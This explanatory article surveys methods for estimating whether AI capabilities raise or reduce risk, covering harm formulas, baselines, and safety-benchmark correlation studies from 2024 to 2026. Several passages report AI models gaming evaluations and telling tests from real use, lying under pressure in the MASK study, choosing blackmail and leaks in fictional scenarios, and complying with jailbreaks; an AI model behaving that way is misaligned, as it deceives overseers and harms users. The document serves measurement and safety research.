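# Empirical methods for estimating whether an AI capability raises or reduces risk

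## What it means for an AI capability to raise or reduce risk

An AI capability is something that an AI system can do, such as finding flaws in software, imitating a voice or answering questions about laboratory work. Many capabilities are dual-use, meaning they can be used for both beneficial and harmful ends. A system that finds software flaws, for example, helps both criminals who exploit them and engineers who repair them. People who fund, release or regulate AI therefore often have to judge whether a capability will cause more harm than it prevents. Researchers have tried to estimate this by comparing test scores across models, randomly assigning volunteers to receive AI help, questioning experts, scoring technologies against written criteria, and counting reported crimes before and after a model's release. In each case they want to know the capability's net effect on harm, but few of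 these methods measure it directly.

Much of the interest in whether an AI capability raises or reduces risk comes from differential technological development, a proposal to change the order in which technologies arrive by speeding up those that reduce risk and slowing down those that increase it. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, introducing a preprint on the subject, credit the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who set it out in his book *Superintelligence*. The published paper, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), uses low-emission technology as a precedent and extends the idea to synthetic biology and AI. Using the proposal requires telling the two kinds of technology apart, preferably before either is widespread.

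*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites a 1955 essay in which the mathematician John von Neumann argued that the parts of technology are too intertwined for anyone to suppress only the bad ones. He added that attempts to keep military science separate from open science work for perhaps five years. This is a strong argument against permanent bans but a weaker one against changing the order in which technologies arrive, because five years may be enough to put a defense in place.

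A second difficulty is that whether a capability raises or reduces risk can depend on circumstances outside the technology itself. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, argue that one AI system can favor attackers in one domain and defenders in another, depending on who has access, how easily users can modify it, what safeguards it has and the society around it. They expect attackers to have a natural advantage in many cases, since exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything. They support this with examples but do not measure it. Other researchers model how the balance between attackers and defenders changes as both invest more.

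### Expected harm and its sign

The AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology treats risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk continuously, builds on this and defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm from a system's behavior over a stated period. Expected harm is the average harm over the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 billion loss counts as $1 million of expected harm.

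The sign of a capability is the sign of the difference between expected harm in the world with the capability and expected harm in the world without it. A positive sign means the capability raises risk, and a negative sign means it lowers risk. The baseline is the level of harm or performance without the capability.

Nobody can observe both worlds, so analysts break harm into pieces that they can estimate separately. For each type of attack, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write expected annual harm as

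harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds and h is the average damage per success. The change due to AI is then

change in harm = (N₁ × P₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

with 1 marking the world with AI and 0 the baseline. Adding up this difference over all types of attack gives the total.

Each term can change for its own reasons. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) further splits N into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes, because AI could both draw in new attackers and make existing ones faster. Defenders also affect all three terms. Better detection lowers P, faster recovery lowers h, and if attacks are no longer worthwhile, some attackers give up and N falls.

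A hypothetical example shows how the terms combine. Suppose that fraudsters make 1,000 attempts a year against a bank's customers, that 2% succeed, and that each success costs $50,000. The fraudsters then start using AI, and the bank does so later.

| Situation | Attempts | Success rate | Damage per success | Total harm | Change from no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1,000 | 2% | $50,000 | $1.0m | none |
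| Fraudsters use AI | 1,500 | 3% | $50,000 | $2.25m | +$1.25m |
| Bank's AI cuts success to 1.5% | 1,500 | 1.5% | $50,000 | $1.125m | +$0.125m |
| Bank's AI cuts success to 1% | 1,500 | 1% | $50,000 | $0.75m | −$0.25m |

With 1,500 attempts, the break-even success rate is about 1.33%. AI has made the bank's customers worse off if the actual rate is higher, and better off if it is lower.

### Why one term cannot give the sign

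A researcher who looked at only one column of the table could reach the wrong conclusion. In the third row, the success rate drops from 2% to 1.5%, so someone who measured only that would report that customers were safer, when they were losing $125,000 a year more than before. Someone who counted only attempts would see a 50% rise in the last row and conclude that harm had increased, although total harm had fallen by a quarter. The average loss per fraud is the same in every row, so measuring it alone would reveal neither change.

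A study that measures only one term can get the size of the change in risk wrong, as well as its direction. A laboratory study might correctly find that the fraudsters' AI makes each attempt 50% more likely to succeed. But if the number of attempts has also grown, the two increases multiply, and total harm could more than double. The terms also influence each other. A higher chance of success would presumably attract more attackers, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves out this link.

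A similar problem arises within P. Most attacks need several steps to go right, and the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step. Say the fraudster must reach a customer (20%), persuade them (20%) and get the money past the bank's checks (50%), which together give the original 2%. AI that raises the chance of persuasion to 30% brings the total to 3%. If the bank then cuts the chance of getting past its checks to 25%, the total falls to 1.5%, but a test of persuasion would give the same result as before the cut.

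Published estimates also leave out terms, usually the benefit to defenders. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a highly capable model would add about $67.9 billion a year in cybercrime harm. They chose the inputs for illustration and describe the result as gross harm, with the benefit of defensive AI set to zero. To test how much this omission matters, they reduced the harm from common crimes such as phishing and off-the-shelf malware, which is about 73% of the total. Cutting that harm by 75% still left $30.7 billion, and removing it entirely left about $18 billion.

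That check cannot turn the sign negative because it only subtracts harm that AI added. Defensive AI would also stop some crime committed without AI, which the same paper estimates costs roughly $500 billion a year, including security spending. Preventing about 14% of that cost would cancel the $67.9 billion. Nobody has shown that defensive AI prevents that much, but the model excludes the possibility. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) handles this better by assessing what AI adds to attacks and to defenses separately before judging which gains more.

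### Why the sign depends on the baseline

The fraud table compares each case with a world with no AI. Suppose instead that the fraudsters already have their AI and the bank is deciding whether to buy its own, which would cut the success rate to 1.5%. Harm would fall from $2.25m to $1.125m, so the bank's system has a negative sign and is worth having. The two systems together still have a positive sign relative to a world with no AI, so the sign depends on the baseline.

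People who assess AI models usually call the difference in risk from a baseline "marginal risk". In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) list four baselines: human performance, the state of the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. They found that at least six of the thirteen organizations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to the competitor baseline. OpenAI's April 2025 framework used two kinds of baseline: the company judged whether a model gives novices dangerous biological help by comparing it with the tools available in 2021, and it could adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections.

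*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that letting anyone download a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, adds little risk if the model provides only what people can already get cheaply and easily. This is a good reason to compare a model with what already exists, but the paper notes that most evaluations still skip this comparison.

Risk can build up when developers repeatedly judge each new model against the previous one. If each model is allowed to add 10% to the harm left by the last, eight releases can more than double it, though no single release looks alarming. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this outcome and asks developers to state which kind of baseline they use. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, compare the gradual increase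 to slowly heating water that a frog does not notice. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that the problem is worse for downloadable models, because a company can switch off its own service but cannot recall copies.

The right baseline depends on the question. A developer estimating how much harm one release would add has to include the models already available in the baseline. A government asking whether AI as a whole has made fraud worse needs to compare against a world without AI, or at least against a fixed date. Whichever baseline they use, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the change in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

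### Four statistical ideas

A correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, usually on a scale from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) to +1 (they always rise together), with 0 meaning neither pattern. The Spearman correlation, common in comparisons of AI models, uses only rank order. It is +1 if two lists put the same items in the same order. Correlations are easy to compute but do not identify causes. For example, banks that lose the most to fraud may buy the most detection software, and the software would then correlate with heavy losses even if it worked well.

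A randomized trial deals with that problem by assigning volunteers at random to work either with AI or with, say, only the internet, and comparing the results. Because nobody chose their own group, the groups differ on average only in the help they received. In AI research the usual aim is to measure uplift, meaning how much better people perform a task with AI help than with the tools they would otherwise use. Such a trial normally helps estimate P in the formula, and often just one step of P.

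Any such result comes from a limited number of attempts, so the estimate is uncertain. A 95% confidence interval, the usual choice, is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time. Anterola and colleagues describe an AI system that completes a simulated attack in 2 of 10 tries. The estimate is 20%, but the interval runs from roughly 3% to 56%. The bank's baseline is uncertain for the same reason. Twenty frauds in 1,000 attempts are consistent with an underlying success rate of about 1.2% to 3.1%, or annual harm of about $0.6m to $1.5m. Both of the defended outcomes in the table lie inside that range, so one year of data could not show whether AI had increased or reduced harm.

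Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. A trial with 1,000 attempts in each group would detect a rise from 2% to 3% only about 30% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time, the usual target, would take roughly 3,800 attempts in each group. Low power matters for safety claims because a study that finds no significant uplift may have been too small to detect one. For catastrophes that have never happened, no feasible study could detect a change in the rate by counting events.

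### Three questions for each method

The first question about any method is which of N, P and h it helps estimate, for attackers or for defenders, and against which baseline. A method has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. A trial that shows large uplift at one step of an attack may be excellent evidence about that step without showing whether the capability raises or reduces overall risk.

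A method is reliable if it gives the same answer when someone repeats it with other models, people or data. Anterola and colleagues discuss a simulated 32-step attack on a mock corporate network. The UK's AI Security Institute first reported that Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later evaluation found 6 of 10. With so few attempts, chance alone could account for the difference.

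Finally, a method's manipulability is how easily an interested party could change its result without changing the real risk. In the same simulated attack, raising the amount of text the AI could process from 10 million to 100 million tokens (word fragments) improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of leveling off. A developer who wanted a reassuring score could run the test with a small token budget, so Anterola and colleagues want the budget and the number of attempts fixed in advance. The AI system can also distort the result. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, the most advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Baselines can be manipulated too. Williams and colleagues point out that a company that overrates a rival's model, or underrates the rival's safeguards, can use the comparison to justify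 weakening its own safeguards.

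## Safety benchmarks and general capability: the 2024 correlation study

Comparing test scores takes fewer resources than running a trial or convening experts, because it needs only a set of AI models and a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests that give each model a score. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used such scores in *Safetywashing* to test whether the benchmarks that researchers present as measures of AI safety capture anything beyond general ability. They concluded that around half mostly do not. Their paper introduced the method, and later audits such as *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) have re-examined the question on newer models.

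The main results of the 2024 study come from 26 chat models whose weights anyone could download, including Llama 2, Llama 3, Falcon and Qwen 1.5, all released by mid-2024. Closed commercial models were technically hard to include, so the study covers only one, GPT-4o, in an appendix, where it scored well above all the others. The numbers below therefore describe a past generation of AI, but the reasoning and its problems do not depend on the generation.

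Ren and colleagues took the word "safetywashing" in their title from Scholl (2022), who proposed it by analogy with greenwashing, the practice of making a company look kinder to the environment than it is. Scholl expected that as money flowed into AI safety, people would have more reason to pass off ordinary AI work as safety work. (A reader replied that people in AI ethics were already using the term in 2018.) Ren and colleagues narrowed the term to mean presenting an improvement in capability as an improvement in safety, which they could test. Their aim is what they call differential safety progress, meaning improvements that help a model's safety more than its other properties.

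### How the method works

The method starts from a table with one row per model and one column per ability test. Ren and colleagues used twelve tests, including MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MedQA (medical exam questions). They standardized each column to mean 0 and variance 1 by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of spread. Otherwise, tests with widely scattered scores would count for more than tests with a narrow range.

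They then applied principal component analysis, a technique for summarizing many columns in a few. The first principal component is the set of weights, one per test, that makes the weighted sum of scores differ as much as possible from model to model. That weighted sum is the general capability score:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

where each z is a model's standardized score on one test and each w is that test's weight. If models that do well on one test tend to do well on the rest, a single sum will capture most of the differences between them. Here it captured 70.8% of the variance for the chat models. For 27 base models, which have learned to predict text but have not had the further training that turns a model into a chat assistant, it captured 78.3%. The chat scores ran from 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B to −7.56 for the smallest Qwen model. Zero is simply the average of the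 set, so the scores only rank models against each other.

Psychologists have long summarized human test results in a similar way, calling the summary general intelligence, or *g*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) makes the parallel explicit by treating 39 models as the test-takers and 14 benchmarks as the tests.

For each safety benchmark, Ren and colleagues arranged the scoring so that a higher number meant a safer model. They then computed the Spearman correlation between that score and the capability score. A small example shows the calculation. Suppose that five models have these ranks:

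| Model | Capability rank | Safety rank | Difference (d) | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

When there are no ties, the Spearman correlation is

1 − (6 × sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of models. The squared differences add up to 4, which gives 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The two rankings agree except that two neighboring pairs have swapped places. The study would print this as 80%, which does not mean that safety is 80% capability. Squaring 0.8 gives 0.64, the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for, so about a third of the variation remains.

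The last step repeats the calculation with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, in place of the capability score. Where no public figure existed, the study estimated compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens, which let it cover 21 of the 26 chat models. Compute is a useful check because it does not depend on the choice of ability tests.

The researchers based their standard for a high correlation on how closely ability tests correlate with each other. The math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams that test much the same skills, correlate at 81.5%. The ability tests in the study correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. A safety benchmark that correlates with the capability score about that closely is hard to distinguish from another ability test. The researchers treated correlations below 40% as low.

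### What the correlations were

The table gives results for chat models. A positive number means more capable models scored as safer, and a negative number means they scored as less safe.

| Benchmark | What a high score reflects | Correlation with capability score | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Right answers about long documents | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral judgments | 82.2% | 81.6% |
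| ANLI | Sound inferences from sentences chosen to fool earlier models | 81.5% | 86.1% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that an AI judge rates highly | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| GPQA | Right answers to graduate-level science questions | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% | 2.8% |
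| Three sets of jailbreaks | Refusing despite inputs built to get round refusals | −28.4% to −42.8% | −9.2% to −22.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful or power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | −81.1% to −87.5% | −83.0% to −91.1% |

Safety benchmarks that share a label can correlate very differently with general capability. ETHICS tests whether a model knows what people consider right, while the sycophancy test and MACHIAVELLI test how it behaves, and only ETHICS scores improved with capability. Benchmarks for adversarial robustness, the ability to withstand inputs designed to cause mistakes, also differed. ANLI was written to trip up language models, but by 2024 it had become an ordinary test of ability, and jailbreak tests had not. Image recognition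 showed the same divide. Accuracy on a set of naturally confusing photographs had a 97.9% correlation with ordinary accuracy, while resistance to computed distortions of an image had a −41.8% correlation.

The Center for AI Safety, which is behind both WMDP and the correlation study, describes the benchmark as 3,668 multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Ren and colleagues reversed the scoring, so that a model with less of this knowledge counts as safer. The strongly negative correlations therefore mean that more capable models know more about these subjects. That is a reasonable warning, but the minus sign comes from the scoring rule. Biologists who develop vaccines need some of the same knowledge, and if a benchmark counted it as defensive, the same answers would give a positive correlation.

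The figure of "around half" also depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. GPQA, for example, consists of difficult science questions, so its correlation with general capability is unsurprising. It is on the list because its creators suggested using it to study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors.

The estimates are also imprecise because the study used only 26 models. A measured correlation of 40%, the cutoff for "low", has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0% to 69%, which includes the 67.5% typical of two ability tests. The interval for the weakest jailbreak result, −28.4%, runs from about −61% to +13%, so jailbreak resistance may not decline with capability at all. TruthfulQA's correlation is high throughout its interval, roughly 61% to 91%. These intervals are all too narrow because the models are not independent. Eight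 of the 26 are different sizes of Qwen 1.5.

### How the choice of metric changes the verdict

The clearest case in the study is calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Measures of calibration include the Brier score and RMS calibration error, and lower is better for both. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. RMS calibration error compares the model's confidence with its actual success rate at that level of confidence.

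Ren and colleagues explain the difference by splitting the Brier score into two parts. If c is the model's confidence in its answer and p is how often it is right at that confidence, then, averaged over its answers,

Brier score = (p − c)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is the squared calibration error. The second, the refinement term, does not involve what the model says about its confidence. For a model that is right more often than not, it shrinks as accuracy rises. Three hypothetical models show what follows, each of which always states the same confidence:

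| Model | Right | Stated confidence | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| C | 90% | 70% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

Model B is perfectly calibrated and model C is not, yet C has the better Brier score because it answers more questions correctly. Across the chat models, accuracy had a 95.5% correlation with the Brier score on the same questions, but only a 20.1% correlation with calibration error. Calibration therefore appears to improve automatically with capability when measured by the Brier score, but hardly at all when measured by calibration error.

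The study favors calibration error, but the results in its appendix are less clear-cut. On two other sets of questions, calibration error's correlation with general capability was 47.9% and 38.6%, so one result exceeds the 40% threshold. The correlation fell to between −8.2% and 31.0% after a standard adjustment to the models' confidence. The Brier score is also reasonable for some purposes. If harm comes from people acting on wrong answers, model C, which is wrong 10% of the time, may well be safer than the well-calibrated model B, which is wrong 40% of the time.

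Other benchmarks' correlations with general capability also depend on how answers are scored or which questions are used. On a version of TruthfulQA in which models write their own answers, the correlation for chat models was 32.8% when answers were graded only on truth, and 72.9% when they also had to be informative. A model can score well on truth alone by saying "I have no comment". BBQ, a test of social bias, has one set of questions with too little information to answer and another with enough. Scores on the first set had a correlation of −37.3%, and scores on the second had a correlation of 76.8%. The BBQ paper presented the second set as a comparison for the first, but Ren and colleagues note that Google DeepMind reported results on the second set as a safety metric for its Gemma models.

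### Where the authors would send research money

Ren and colleagues use these numbers to recommend research priorities. They draw on the "bitter lesson" of the computer scientist Rich Sutton, that AI methods able to exploit growing computing power tend to overtake clever methods that cannot. They argue that if a safety property improves as models get larger, it will improve anyway, so researchers should work on problems that will persist or get worse with scale. They would therefore put more effort into jailbreaks and sycophancy than into TruthfulQA. They also ask anyone who proposes a safety benchmark to report its correlation with capability, and they would give credit to a technique that makes a safety property start improving with scale, since that frees researchers for other work.

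An easier remedy would be to hold the model fixed and measure how much a safety technique improves its score, which removes general capability from the comparison. The researchers accept this logic but doubt that the practice would last, because early work on image recognition used robustness metrics that controlled for capability and later work went back to metrics that did not. Their summary of the paper, titled *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, gives another reason for urgency. If AI systems begin to do AI research themselves, there may be little computing power for safety work, and it would be wasted on goals that amount to making models smarter.

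"Safetywashing" also argues that verbal reasoning is a poor guide to which properties improve with scale, and that alignment theory, the tradition of deriving research problems from high-level arguments about advanced AI, is counterproductive for choosing what to work on. The evidence for this is thin. For most areas, the paper lists plausible arguments on both sides, under the heading "dubious", and then gives the correlations. This shows that people can argue either way, but not how often the arguments were right, because nobody wrote down predictions in advance. In one case the paper relies on a verbal argument itself, and correctly. It skips the debate over weapons knowledge because restricting a capability "obviously" correlates negatively with capability.

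*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, also counts against the claim. It tests one of the dubious arguments, the distinction between truthfulness, where a statement matches the world, and honesty, where it matches what the speaker believes. The test put models in situations that rewarded a false statement, then asked about the same facts neutrally to establish what the models "believed", and counted a lie when the two answers conflicted. Across 27 models, accuracy correlated with training compute at 87.3% and honesty at −59.9%, so the verbal distinction had identified two properties that move in opposite directions as compute increases.

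However, the honesty figure may overstate the decline. The scoring does not count evasive answers as lies, or cases where a model has no consistent belief. Smaller models know less and so have fewer beliefs to contradict, which could account for some of their apparent honesty.

### What the correlations mean for harm

A high positive correlation shows that a property improves as models become more capable, but the property may still reduce harm. If more capable models repeat fewer falsehoods, they may do less damage, whether or not the work that produced them counts as safety research. A high correlation gives funders deciding where extra money will matter a reason to fund other work. For a regulator who wants to know how a capability affects risk, it is mildly good news about one kind of harm.

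Improvement may also be too small to matter. The Spearman correlation uses only ranks, so three models that score 90.1, 90.2 and 90.3 in order of capability have a correlation of 100%, just like three that score 30, 60 and 90. Less harm per use can still mean more harm in total if use grows, as with the bank's fraud losses.

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't show whether a benchmark is any good. A test that assigned random scores would have a correlation near zero, and so would a real test with too few questions to rank models reliably. Strongly negative correlations have a different weakness. WMDP's −87.5% for biosecurity is about as far from zero as QuALITY's 88.8%, so WMDP adds about as little information to the capability score. A developer could also improve a WMDP score just by releasing a weaker model.

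Even a well-built benchmark does not measure a harm rate. In the formula for expected harm, N × P × h, a jailbreak score bears on one step of P, the chance that a model complies. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that compliance may not indicate risk because it does not capture whether the information is accurate or usable by a novice. The benchmark also does not measure the number of attackers, the damage each one does or how defenders respond. The 2024 paper warns that capability can improve truthfulness and increase the danger of misuse at the same time, but it offers no way to add the two effects together. Its correlations of 81% on misconceptions and −87% on weapons knowledge have no common unit, so they cannot show whether the capability raises or reduces risk overall.

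The study also excludes what it calls diagnostic benchmarks, which check whether a model has crossed some threshold of ability, and focuses on benchmarks on which researchers try to raise scores. Decisions about releasing a model often rely on diagnostic benchmarks.

### Objections and replies

The most serious objection from readers of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* was that a correlation across models describes how AI happened to develop and may reveal little about the benchmark. More capable models tend to be newer, and their developers may have applied more safety training, so the effects of that training could be mistaken for effects of capability. The same reader added that WMDP's correlation could turn positive if developers start removing weapons knowledge from their best models. One of the paper's authors agreed that the correlations are neither causal nor permanent and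 depend on the choice of models and ability tests. He defended them as a practical starting point for asking which problems will persist.

The study's results for base models partly test whether developers' fine-tuning explains the correlations, because base models have not had the training that usually teaches a model to refuse or be polite. TruthfulQA correlated with capability at 69.7% in base models and 81.2% in chat models, and sycophancy barely changed (−65.6% against −66.8%), so fine-tuning appears to explain little of either correlation. It matters much more for jailbreaks. Resistance to human-written jailbreaks correlated with capability at −79.2% in base models and −31.4% in chat models, which suggests that developers' training offset much of the trend. However, the paper reports that its findings generally do not change markedly between the two groups.

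Testing by AISI supports this reading. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025 and found ways past the safeguards of both, which took an expert 10 minutes for one and more than 7 hours for the other. It attributes this kind of progress to added layers of protection, such as training to refuse and real-time monitoring. Someone relying on a correlation with capability would miss most of that progress or attribute it to the wrong cause.

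The same reader asked why the capability score used principal component analysis rather than a plain average. The author replied that this method gives more weight to tests that distinguish better between models, but he suspected an average would lead to much the same conclusions. Later data support the idea of a common factor. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median Spearman correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories and 0.79 between those in the same category. It warns that comparing models released years apart inflates such correlations, since newer models do better at almost everything. Epoch AI now combines 41 benchmarks into a single capabilities index.

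The number of factors is less settled. The *ADELE technical blog*, on measuring AI abilities, lists analyses that found one, two and three factors, and attributes the differences to the changing set of models and the narrow range of tests. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the second factor is borderline significant and seems to describe models that are good at multi-step tasks but weak at vision and mathematics. If the general score leaves out a skill that matters for a particular harm, a safety benchmark could still be measuring capability even if it correlates poorly with the score.

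That flexibility makes the method easy to manipulate. The reader who raised these objections also noted that researchers could lower a benchmark's correlation by including more models with safety training. They could also choose between the Brier score and calibration error, or between base and chat models, after seeing both results. The author suggests comparing only models built with the same mix of techniques, ideally from one family. This would make the comparison fairer but leave fewer models, since the largest family in the study has eight.

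## The 2026 re-examinations of safety benchmarks

Three studies published between July and September 2026 examined whether safety benchmarks agree with one another, a question the 2024 correlation study mostly left aside. If two benchmarks measure the same kind of safety, they should rank the same models in roughly the same order. Psychological test designers call this convergent validity, meaning that a test correlates strongly with other tests of the same thing. Discriminant validity means that the test correlates less strongly with tests of different things. A new anxiety test, for example, should agree with established anxiety tests and should not mostly track vocabulary. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske set out a method for checking both in 1959. In the 2024 study, Ren and colleagues mainly checked discriminant validity, and only against general ability.

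### A constant answer that beats real models

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues examined four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using software tools. They studied whether a score on one benchmark could stand in for a score on another, because a developer choosing a model for an agent may look at only one. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and judges whether each is unsafe. AgentHarm measures how much of each harmful, multi-step task a model completes. InjecAgent and AgentDojo plant hostile instructions in the material an agent reads and check whether it follows them. The researchers ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, but had AgentDojo scores for only five.

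R-Judge's main score, F1, combines precision, the share of flagged records that are unsafe, with recall, the share of unsafe records that the model flags.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Now take a program that answers "unsafe" every time. Its recall is 1, because it misses nothing. Its precision is p, the share of records in the benchmark that are unsafe, because it flags everything. Therefore

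F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

In R-Judge, 301 of the 571 records are unsafe, so p is 0.527 and the program scores 0.690. Five of the 21 models that gave usable answers scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

The same flaw affects comparisons between real models. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly cleared 97% of the harmless records but missed many unsafe ones, and its F1 was 0.702. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B cleared only 4% of the harmless records. Its other published figures imply that it flagged nearly all the unsafe ones, which would also give it an F1 of about 0.70. The two models therefore look equally good at recognizing danger on F1 alone, even though Llama flagged almost every record as unsafe.

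Labelling every record unsafe earns a higher F1 score as the share of unsafe records rises, and would score 0.89 if they made up 80% of the benchmark. Statisticians already knew about this property of F1, and it is easy to avoid. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on unsafe and harmless records, gives the same strategy 0.5 whatever the mix.

### How the panel and the metric change a correlation

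Across 18 models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of +0.02 between clearing harmless records on R-Judge and safety on AgentHarm. Early in the project, when they had results for seven models, the correlation was −0.64 (−64% in the 2024 study's notation). That seemed to show a trade-off, in which the models that raised the fewest false alarms also completed the most harmful tasks.

To see how easily this could happen, they drew random sets of seven from the 18 models. A quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other. There are 31,824 ways to choose seven models from 18, so roughly 8,000 sets would appear to show a strong relationship. Even the correlation for all 18 is unstable, ranging from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which developer's models are left out.

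The choice of metric matters as much. The table shows how four ways of scoring R-Judge correlate with MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and with how often a model avoids blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The last column excludes what a combined score on MMLU and GPQA, a graduate-level science test, can predict.

| R-Judge score | What it rewards | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks, adjusted for knowledge |
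|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Clearing harmless records | +0.16 | +0.41 |
| Recall | Flagging unsafe records | +0.40 | −0.46 |
| Balanced accuracy | Both equally | +0.71 | +0.19 |
| F1 | Flagging unsafe records with few false alarms | +0.76 | −0.29 |

By the 2024 study's standards, R-Judge is close to an ordinary ability test when scored by F1 but far from one when scored by specificity. The specificity figure was 0.85 when the researchers had only nine models. The values in the last column alternate in sign from row to row, but with 18 models even the largest could easily be due to chance.

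The researchers also compared the combined knowledge score with behavior. Among the 2024–25 models, more knowledgeable ones did better at simulated retail tasks (+0.60) but avoided blackmail and leaks less often (about −0.45). When the researchers added 19 newer models, for 40 in all, the correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks weakened to −0.16, and among the 19 alone it was +0.07. These results don't establish that the relationship is weaker in newer models, because the 95% interval for the change, −0.25 to +0.78, includes zero. The original −0.45 was not clearly different from zero either.

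In the larger panel, more knowledgeable models behaved better among Anthropic's five (+0.71) and OpenAI's eight (+0.59), but worse among Qwen's five (−0.90) and Mistral's four (−1.00). One of the 2024 authors had suggested comparing models from a single family to make the method fairer, but here the sign of the correlation would depend on the family chosen. The groups are also very small, and four models would fall in exactly reverse order by chance one time in 24.

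Models with similar knowledge scores could behave very differently. OpenAI's o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks in 99% of decisions, while DeepSeek-V3 avoided them in 19%. Something other than general knowledge, perhaps safety training, accounts for most of that gap, but the study cannot identify the cause.

One relationship held up after the adjustment for knowledge. AgentHarm correlated at +0.72 with a separate test of whether models comply with harmful requests when users try to bypass their safeguards. Both tests score harmful compliance, so this is evidence of convergent validity for that behavior, though the interval is wide, from +0.17 to +0.97. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so an incompetent model can score well. This may partly explain why Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models.

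### Benchmarks that share a label

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) tests whether 56 benchmarks agree in how they rank 53 models. Researchers have validated few, if any, AI benchmarks, so the team had no trusted test of bias, for example, to check the others against. Instead, they grouped benchmarks by the concept their creators meant to measure and compared the rankings of every pair.

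The researchers discarded eight benchmarks before the main analysis. Four barely separated the best models from the average ones. The other four seemed to reward following the answer format more than ability. On one of these, the researchers had told models to reply with a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions needed two words, and 47 models got all 52 wrong.

Among the remaining 48, benchmarks for the same capability, such as reasoning or knowledge, ranked models fairly consistently. Benchmarks for the same kind of safety agreed much less, with an average correlation 0.29 lower. Pairs of tests for refusal, for bias and for detecting unsafe content often had correlations near or below zero. A model's result on one bias test is therefore a poor guide to how it would do on another. The tests may still be sound, because a word like "bias" may cover several unrelated behaviors.

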